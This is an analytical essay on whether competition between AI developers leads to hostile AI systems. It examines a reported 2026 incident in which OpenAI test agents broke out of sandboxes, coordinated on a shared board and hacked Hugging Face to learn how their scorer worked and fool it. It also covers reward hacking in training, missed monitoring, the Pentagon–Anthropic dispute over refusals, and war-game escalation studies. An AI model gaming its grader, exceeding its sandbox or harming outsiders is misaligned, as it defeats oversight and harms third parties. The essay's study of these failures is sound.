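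Zvi raises a deeper problem. To lead other companies in safety, Anthropic also builds some of the most capable models, which gives its competitors a reason to go faster. Amodei admits that being at the front gives a company more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company in second place. Zvi takes this to mean that Anthropic could fall back a little and keep much of its influence. Neither has tried to estimate how much influence it would lose or how much the field would slow down.

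## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to, and OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until July 20. The agents were therefore hostile without OpenAI intending it, but it is much harder to establish whether rivalry contributed.

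### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent receives software with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it runs such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. It had switched some safeguards off to measure what the models could do without them. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computers that should have kept them off the internet and away from one another.

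For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used a shared internal service as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests, but contact with the board made agents much more likely to take part. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began joined in.

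The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### What the agents were after

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. They soon worked out the flags by other means, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to read a record of their work and fail them for cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so they could fool it. An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that took part in the attack during its busiest hour, and found that 97 were interested in the scorer. This was the main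 motive for about 60, while roughly 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR's researchers had no time to check these labels in detail.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to the search for solutions, which it calls "a primary driver". It also says that the scorer was the reason many agents kept attacking days after they had the correct flag, so the accounts are closer than they look. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed, and the attack gained them nothing.

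A Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

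### How training can produce harm without hostility

OpenAI had trained the models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores highly. If a pass scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, then on a task that can't be passed honestly, honest work and giving up both score 0. A cheat that works one time in a hundred scores 0.01 on average, so training favours it. This is true even if the cheat harms outsiders, unless the developer subtracts points for the harm.

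If the developer rarely catches cheating, the penalty has to be large. Suppose a successful cheat earns one point, cheats work half the time, and the developer detects one attempt in a hundred. The penalty must exceed 50 points (0.5 ÷ 0.01) for cheating to lose points on average. The developer could instead give credit for stopping. Stopping beats cheating if the credit is larger than the cheat's chance of success, but too much credit teaches agents to abandon tasks that are merely difficult. OpenAI plans to reward models for correctly recognising broken tasks, which requires somebody to know which tasks are broken.

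OpenAI found that its training had rewarded cheating in this way. One agent had to recreate a piece of software. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model behind most of the attack.

The agents' score left out Hugging Face's losses, so training can create an externality even without a competitor.

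### Attributing an incident to competition

Rivalry contributed to the attack if OpenAI would have trained, tested or supervised these agents more carefully under a common rule, but a single incident rarely shows whether that is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack like this was 50 percent in a race and 20 percent under a common rule. If racing never prevents an attack, three in five of the attacks that happen in a race would not have happened under the rule ((0.5 − 0.2) ÷ 0.5), but we wouldn't know whether a particular attack was among them. Nobody has estimated either chance for July 2026, so evidence on whether rivalry contributed has to come from how OpenAI made its decisions.

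There are three candidate explanations: a training failure that any developer would face, badly designed tests, and haste or underinvestment under competitive pressure. More than one could be true, since competitive pressure could lead a company to leave a faulty test unfixed.

### A training failure

Models have exploited badly specified rewards for at least a decade. In an older example from OpenAI, a game-playing agent circled a boat-racing course collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. The company says that all current frontier models cheat in some form, and that the size of its training runs makes it hard to ensure every task has a proper solution. It also thinks the message board grew out of legitimate training in teamwork, which the agents applied where they should have worked alone. A monopolist that trained agents the same way could have had all of these problems.

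This explanation would be weaker if another developer had trained equally capable agents in a similar way without cheating becoming more common. It would also be weaker if OpenAI's staff had noticed that training was rewarding serious cheating and had left it alone to save time. OpenAI says it discovered the trend afterwards, using monitoring tools it improved in response to the attack. Outsiders can't confirm this. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for METR to investigate, none of which was how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's findings, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions without an acknowledgement.

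OpenAI has some reason to favour this explanation, since a problem that every developer shares reflects less badly on any one of them. But the evidence that training rewarded cheating is probably sound, because it is unflattering to the company and fits what METR saw in the agents' reasoning.

### Faulty tests

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI also let some agents work for far longer than its customers' agents can, and agents that worked longer were more likely to find the board.

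How dangerous a model is can also depend heavily on its instructions and software. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software.

Other developers have had similar incidents. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Meta and Google also disclosed incidents in 2026 that involved faulty test set-ups. Competition could still be a cause, because all four companies are in the same race, and a shared pressure to hurry would produce the same pattern as a shared technical difficulty.

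The UK's AI Security Institute is a better comparison because it is a government body that tests models but doesn't sell them. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* mentions separate incidents involving the Institute and the security company Irregular. An incident at the Institute suggests that containing these agents is difficult even for an organisation without commercial rivals, although the models still come from competing companies.

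The main evidence against blaming ExploitGym is an earlier incident outside ExploitGym. In May, during training, an agent working on a spreadsheet task tried to get round its restrictions because it couldn't open some linked files. But that task, too, was accidentally impossible. A more decisive experiment would give the same agents only solvable tasks. If they still broke out, the design of the tests would be a minor cause.

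### Haste and underinvestment

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws attention to the signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's own timeline includes these:

- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **June 27:** a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary.
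- **July 4 to 6:** the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it, and rebuilt it.
- **July 7:** the cyber tests resumed. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

OpenAI also ran these tests without AI monitors, which it was already using to read models' reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The purpose of the tests explains why OpenAI switched off filters that block hacking, but not why it ran them without monitors, which could have watched the agents without lowering their scores.

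This looks like underinvestment, but competition may not be the cause. OpenAI had put its strongest protections on the products that customers use, where a failure would lose it business. A monopolist would have a similar reason to neglect internal tests whose failures would harm outsiders.

In its post on the causes, OpenAI blames poor escalation, saying that the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not understand the significance of the message board, which another team had seen in May. The post mentions no launch date, budget or competitor. This is weak evidence that competitive pressure played no part, because a company preparing to sell shares has little reason to disclose that it was rushing. METR couldn't determine whether it was, since the agreed questions also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the warnings.

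About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release, which is some evidence against a rushed launch. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company had first called it a "pre-release" model. Even an unreleased model can matter in a race if it helps to train its successors, but METR did not investigate that possibility.

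### The departing researcher's charge

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both companies of caring more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which makes a financial motive less likely.

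His evidence is more limited than his accusation. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He worried about what would happen as the pressure grew, since people who have to race "have to cut corners". He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he had apparently left OpenAI by about the time its agents began using the message board. He is therefore a poor source on OpenAI's decisions in June and July.

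Coxon also gave different explanations for the two companies' conduct, in posts that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks but race because they believe nobody else will act responsibly, which describes distortion. Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, haven't deeply absorbed the risks. If so, they might have been just as careless without a competitor, so his testimony only partly supports blaming competition for OpenAI's accident.

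Internal messages would be much stronger evidence. The "Code Orange" announcement of 2025 linked a product decision at OpenAI to competitors. An instruction to staff to keep the tests running in June because a competitor was close would similarly link that decision to rivalry. Records showing that the on-call staff misread the alert, without a schedule in mind, would count against rivalry as a cause.

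### What the later pauses show

OpenAI acted quickly once it knew what had happened, blocking ExploitGym on July 20 and stopping all training and use of the research model by July 25. It later paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards. It did this without waiting for its rivals to agree, and says the work came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

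OpenAI could therefore have taken more care earlier, at least in the sense that it had the power to stop. The delays also support the second step of the claim, that safety can slow a developer down. But the pauses don't show what OpenAI would have chosen in June, when it understood less and faced no public scandal. After the attack, OpenAI had more to lose by carrying on as before, so even a company that had felt strong pressure to race might have stopped.

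Poor communication seems a more likely reason than competition for the failure to stop one test run on June 27, because stopping it would have delayed only one set of results. Competition is a more plausible reason for the lack of monitoring across all internal tests, because monitors use computing power and engineers that could otherwise go towards better models. OpenAI says it is now devoting significantly more computing power to monitoring.

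Training that rewarded cheating, impossible tasks and weak containment explain most of what the agents did. Rivalry may help explain why OpenAI supervised them so lightly, but no published evidence connects a particular decision to a competitor. It is therefore plausible, but unproven, that the lack of a binding agreement (the third step) led to a change in the system or its testing (the fourth) in this case.

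Nobody has published an explanation of the advice to let the test continue on June 27 comparable to what investigators of the Uber crash learned about why engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The Decoder reports that METR has called for root-cause investigations into, among other things, whether misbehaviour traces back to particular training runs. To judge what part rivalry played, investigators would also need OpenAI's schedules, its staffing decisions and its managers' messages from that week.

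## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the simulated wars

An army may want an AI system because it can act against people, whereas OpenAI never asked its agents to attack Hugging Face. Military contracts are therefore an obvious place to look for hostile systems that work as planned. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government cut the company off, and within hours, as Axios reported, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

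### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) show that Anthropic had accommodated them considerably. It built Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and let military customers use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement.

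That autumn the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency that lawfully buys millions of location records may lack the staff to turn them into a profile of each person, but a language model could build those profiles.

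Anthropic had little power to enforce either limit. It couldn't see what the military asked Claude, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model that the department had installed. If officers had broken the rules and Anthropic had found out, it could at most have complained of a breach of contract.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. Hegseth also told Amodei that the department had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns.

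Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even outside defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) attributes the breakdown of months of talks to the two exceptions.

### The department's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that authority over the military should rest with the president and Congress, who are elected and answer for what it does, rather than with an unelected software supplier. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

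This is a serious argument even for people who share Anthropic's worries. Another supplier might object to defending a particular ally, or to a war that its chief executive considers unwise. If every supplier could restrict the use of its software according to its objections, a few executives could veto policies that voters had chosen.

Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military can't plan around a critical AI supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had suggested officials call it in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. An officer with a few minutes to stop an attack couldn't rely on that arrangement.

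Claude had sometimes refused government requests. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) lists refused requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

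Anthropic accepts much of the argument about authority. In early March it wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that its exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. It had also offered to help the department move to another supplier. The democratic argument justifies switching suppliers, but it does much less to justify punishing Anthropic, because a government's right to decide how it uses a product doesn't oblige anyone to sell it.

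The argument also relies heavily on the word "lawful". American law contains no general ban on autonomous weapons. The department's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can revise it.

The department may not have wanted to do either of the things Anthropic refused to allow. WFMD, a Maryland radio station, quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, the department could have granted both exceptions without losing anything it wanted, and Anthropic was risking a great deal of revenue to prevent uses the department hadn't planned. The dispute seems to have been mainly about who would decide which uses to allow in future.

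### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the supply chain label in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who might deny, disrupt or manipulate its operation |
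| Early ruling | March 26: suspended the government's measures | April 8: refused to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the department, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It had also kept negotiating with Anthropic. On March 2 Michael wrote a memorandum describing the company as an unacceptable threat to national security, and two days later he emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the draft contract.

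Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion for the appeals court in Washington accepts that Anthropic may have had "noble intentions" but holds that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of work its contractors do for it, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

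Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Disclosure matters beyond this case because a buyer can plan around restrictions stated in a contract but not hidden ones.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court still hadn't decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought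 the court would probably grant the request, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic's request. They argued that no company could keep its safety promises if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a supply chain label, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures would eliminate between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. One partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration from Claude to a competing model.

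These losses are good evidence for the second step of the claim, since they show that a limit on use can reduce a developer's revenue. But the pressure came from a customer. Rivalry between developers helped make the customer's threat credible, because Hegseth could realistically expel Anthropic only if somebody else could do the work.

### When the buyer can replace the supplier

OpenAI began replacing Anthropic before the deadline passed. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* cites a New York Times report that Altman contacted Michael one day after the ultimatum, and that they had a framework within another 24 hours. OpenAI accepted "all lawful use", the wording Anthropic had been resisting.

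OpenAI said its own limits ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons. It also planned to keep its models on cloud servers, where its own safeguards would run. But the published contract language on weapons applied only where law, regulation or department policy already required human control. If the department relaxed its policy, OpenAI's limit would relax too, while Anthropic's would have stayed in force, at least formally.

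The terms changed again within days. Some ChatGPT users switched to Claude, which rose to the top of Apple's App Store, and OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal. Altman admitted that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Kundu, 2026, *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to curb mass surveillance*). The revised contract prohibited the department from intentionally using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Critics noted that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" might still let the government collect Americans' data as a by-product of watching someone else.

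A buyer needs only one willing supplier. Suppose four companies can build the same system, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of refusing a particular use. The chance that all four refuse is 24 percent (0.7⁴), so the buyer has a 76 percent chance of finding a willing supplier, even though each company will probably refuse. With only one supplier, that chance would be 30 percent. If one company refuses, the buyer can turn to another, so the refusal changes what the buyer gets only if the remaining suppliers also refuse or offer something worse.

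Other models could not fully replace Claude, however. Hegseth had praised its "exquisite capabilities", and the department gave itself 180 days to remove it. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding security flaws. A company's refusal therefore has more effect when the company is ahead of its competitors, and this gives cautious developers an uncomfortable reason to stay ahead.

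The revised surveillance clause is the best evidence that Anthropic's refusal changed the terms. The department accepted a written limit on surveillance in its contract with OpenAI only days after expelling Anthropic for insisting on one. The limit covered bought data, which government agencies have often obtained without a warrant. Without Anthropic's refusal there would probably have been no public outcry, and without the outcry OpenAI would have had little reason to reopen the contract. There is no comparable evidence that the terms on autonomous weapons changed.

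Contracts with other suppliers would give stronger evidence of the refusal's effect. Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. If the department's later agreements with other developers contained OpenAI's surveillance clause, the refusal would have shifted the general terms. Records might also show that officials dropped a planned use, or added a human check, because no good supplier would accept the work otherwise. If the department instead carried out the same plan with another company's model, the refusal changed only the supplier.

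In addition to a contract's limits on customers, a model's training determines what it will do for them. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", a phrase revealed through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. OpenAI replied that the final signed contract did not contain the phrase, according to *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (Direct Message News, 2026).

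The request is closer to the fourth step of the claim than the dispute over contracts is, because it concerns the system itself. It may still have an innocent purpose. An analyst can't use a model that won't summarise an intercepted message about a bombing, and fixing that would also lower the refusal rate. To tell whether the Pentagon wanted more than this, we would need to know which refusals it hoped to remove.

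Rivalry may have distorted the outcome in two ways. OpenAI might have held out for firmer limits if they had bound every supplier. There is some support for this, since Altman said that Anthropic should get the same terms and that his own announcement had been rushed. The department might also have accepted limits if they had bound China's army. That seems less likely, because Hegseth objected to a supplier having any veto, and he could object to that even if there were no rival army. The Pentagon case is therefore better evidence of competition between suppliers than of an arms race.

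### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

Amodei claims that language models aren't ready to direct weapons. Several research teams have had models play national leaders to try to learn how the models would behave with military power.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, one language model played the leaders of all eight fictional countries for 14 turns. The leaders could choose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. The team ran each of five models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base) ten times in each of three scenarios: a neutral situation, the aftermath of an invasion and the aftermath of a cyberattack.

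All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and many built up their weapons even when nobody had attacked. The researchers gave each action a score that rose steeply with its severity. In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes were rare and came mostly from GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. Its stated reason for one strike was that it had the weapons and might as well use them. No sensible government would use that version to make decisions, and all five models are now obsolete.

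Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, used much newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

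At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. No model surrendered or made a concession, although eight of the available actions allowed it. At most, the models reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance.

The models behaved differently from one another. When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, but when they were high, it often went further. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a fixed end but became far more aggressive when it knew a deadline was approaching. Replacing one supplier with another might therefore change the advice an army receives, even if the contracts are identical. Anthropic's caution about contracts is also a poor guide to how its models would play.

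In a simpler test, the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 400 scenarios written by experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o recommended escalation less often than Qwen2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small version of Llama 3.1.

### Would people do better?

Neither Rivera's team nor Payne had human players, so the 95 percent figure has no human baseline. Perhaps people given the same crises and ladder of actions would also have used tactical weapons in most games. The sample is also small. If the games were independent, 20 nuclear games out of 21 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 76 to nearly 100 percent.

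For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had OpenAI's language models simulate teams facing the same choices. The experts and the models made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices varied with the model used and how the researchers set up the discussion.

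The simulated teams were also far too harmonious, and describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Real advisers are useful partly because they disagree, so a model that imitates them without the disagreement could give a leader false confidence that someone has considered the objections.

In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly examined American war games from the Cold War and found that the officials and officers who played them were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. This suggests that Payne's models are more likely than people to use them, but the Cold War games differed from Payne's in too many ways to say how much more likely.

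### From games to wars

Payne's result depends heavily on his prompts, so the 95 percent figure is not the chance of nuclear war if an AI system advised a president. His models had to play leaders in severe crises, some of which threatened the survival of their governments, and every turn presented nuclear weapons as an option. GPT-5.2's response to deadlines shows how much one detail can change a model's behaviour. A staff officer who asked the same model to list ways of calming a border incident would be giving it a very different task.

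The models also had nothing to lose. When a model orders a strike in a game, it produces some text and the game continues, whereas a president who orders a real strike may kill millions of people, including people he knows. The models may well have recognised that they were in a game, where escalation is often a good way to win. People in war games face no real danger either, but they still fear nuclear weapons and have professional reputations to protect.

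Training text may also lead models to escalate. Rivera and colleagues suggest this may happen because the literature on international relations concentrates on how conflicts grow. Novels and films do the same, because escalation makes a better story than a quiet settlement. Researchers could test this explanation by giving models a dispute with the same payoffs in an unfamiliar setting, such as one between two companies that could each ruin the other. If the models made concessions there, writing about war would be a likely cause of their escalation in the nuclear games.

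Some of these objections are also reasons to worry about real use. A real crisis would also resemble the war stories in the training text, and it would involve deadlines. An adviser that becomes much more aggressive when somebody mentions a deadline is unsafe even if it is calm the rest of the time. The experiments support the modest conclusion that language models can make dangerous recommendations in this role and that nobody can yet predict when they will.

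No armed force is publicly known to let a language model choose between peace and war. According to Fox News, the American military confirmed that it had used "advanced AI tools" in the conflict with Iran but said that people made the final decisions. Payne doesn't expect any government to give a machine control of its nuclear arsenal. A more realistic worry is that a model summarises the intelligence and ranks the options, and a tired officer approves the first one. The fifth step would then depend on how carefully the officer checks the model's work, which none of these experiments measured.

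### Less time to check

Fear of a faster enemy could shorten that check even if nobody wants it shortened. Suppose that software on each side of a tense border recommends whether to strike, and that both armies give their officers half an hour to review each recommendation. One army then comes to believe that the other has cut its review to three minutes. If it keeps its own half-hour, it may lose its missile launchers before anyone has approved a response, so it cuts its review too. The other army notices and does the same, even if the first army was wrong about it. The security dilemma therefore applies to review time as well as to weapons.

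The shorter review can lead to more mistaken strikes. In an invented example, the software wrongly recommends a strike in one alert out of a hundred, and officers catch nine out of ten of these errors in half an hour but only half of them in three minutes. Out of 1,000 alerts, the software would wrongly recommend ten strikes, and the shorter review would raise the number carried out from one to five. A real case from 1983 shows why review time matters. A Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

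This would be a clear distortion, because each army would keep the longer review if it knew that the other had to do the same. Bob Work described the same situation when he worried about adversaries' "machine speed". In his January 2026 memorandum, which required the "any lawful use" clause, Hegseth treats military AI as a race that the fastest side wins, and judges that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned systems. This shows that a government has accepted the reasoning, but not that any commander has shortened a review because of it.

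The pressure may be lower than the example suggests. A country whose missiles are hidden on submarines can absorb a first strike and still retaliate, so it doesn't have to decide in three minutes. AI could also give commanders more time to think if it sorts through the intelligence in seconds and leaves them the rest of the half-hour. The outcome depends on whether they use that time for checking or act sooner instead.

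The best-known report of very short reviews is *'Lavender'*, Yuval Abraham's 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine. It quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a targeting system, also called Lavender, had marked in Gaza, mostly to check that the target was male. The Israeli army denied that it relied on the system in this way and said that analysts examined each target independently. Lavender was not a language model, and Hamas had no faster system for Israel to keep up with. If the officers' account is accurate, the pressure came from commanders who wanted more targets, so a human check can become a formality without an arms race.

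A race could make such pressure harder to resist. A rule against it would be hard to verify, because one army can't see how long another army's officers spend on a recommendation. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement doesn't cover the software that detects missiles, ranks responses and estimates how many minutes remain.

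## Models shaped to favour a government or an owner

The Pentagon asked for models that rarely refuse, while China's internet regulator requires models that refuse more often. Both want to decide in advance what a language model will do for its users. Political conflict can shape models this way even without a race between developers, for example when a government fears its opponents or a company's owner dislikes what his chatbot tells people about politics. A developer can then change the model's training data, its further training, its standing instructions or the filters around it.

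The effects of shaping a model this way differ in how much harm they do. A slanted model describes one side more favourably than the evidence warrants, and a model that refuses withholds help with a subject. A model acts against a group when it harms the group's members, for example by abusing them in public or writing unsafe software for them. Only the last of these makes a system hostile in the sense used here, although slants and refusals can be very useful to a government that wants to stay in power.

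### China's "core socialist values"

China's rules on generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes how these requirements are applied to companies and their models. Before offering a service to the public, a company must pass a security assessment, register its algorithms and show that its training data is lawful. It must also screen its model's answers and retrain the model to prevent illegal content. The regulator audits answers to political questions and can fine a company or shut it down. After a campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that the company BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that another,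 360, had improved its blocking of sensitive content.

These rules bind every developer that serves the Chinese public, so the resulting censorship in AI systems comes from the rules themselves rather than from competition among developers. The underlying conflict is between the ruling party and anyone who might organise against it.

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

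Censored training data could explain some of this, because a model can't repeat what censors have removed from the Chinese internet. If so, the same model should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference was far smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two countries' models narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests weaker engineering isn't the main cause. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, came out before the rules took effect, but Pan and Xu caution that its academic origins might explain its openness. They also caution that their study doesn't prove the rules caused the refusals.

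Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, got closer to isolating the politics by changing only the place names. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Some requests asked for help organising other people, and the rest asked only for help expressing an opinion. The table gives the percentage that each group of models refused in English:

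| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place | Organising others | Expressing an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 59.7 | 32.6 |
| Four American | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Two small open models | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 48.6 | 5.6 |

When asked for help with a petition in Canada, the Chinese model Kimi gave a detailed plan, but for Chinese cities it redirected the user to official channels. General caution would not explain why a model treats Beijing differently from an invented city.

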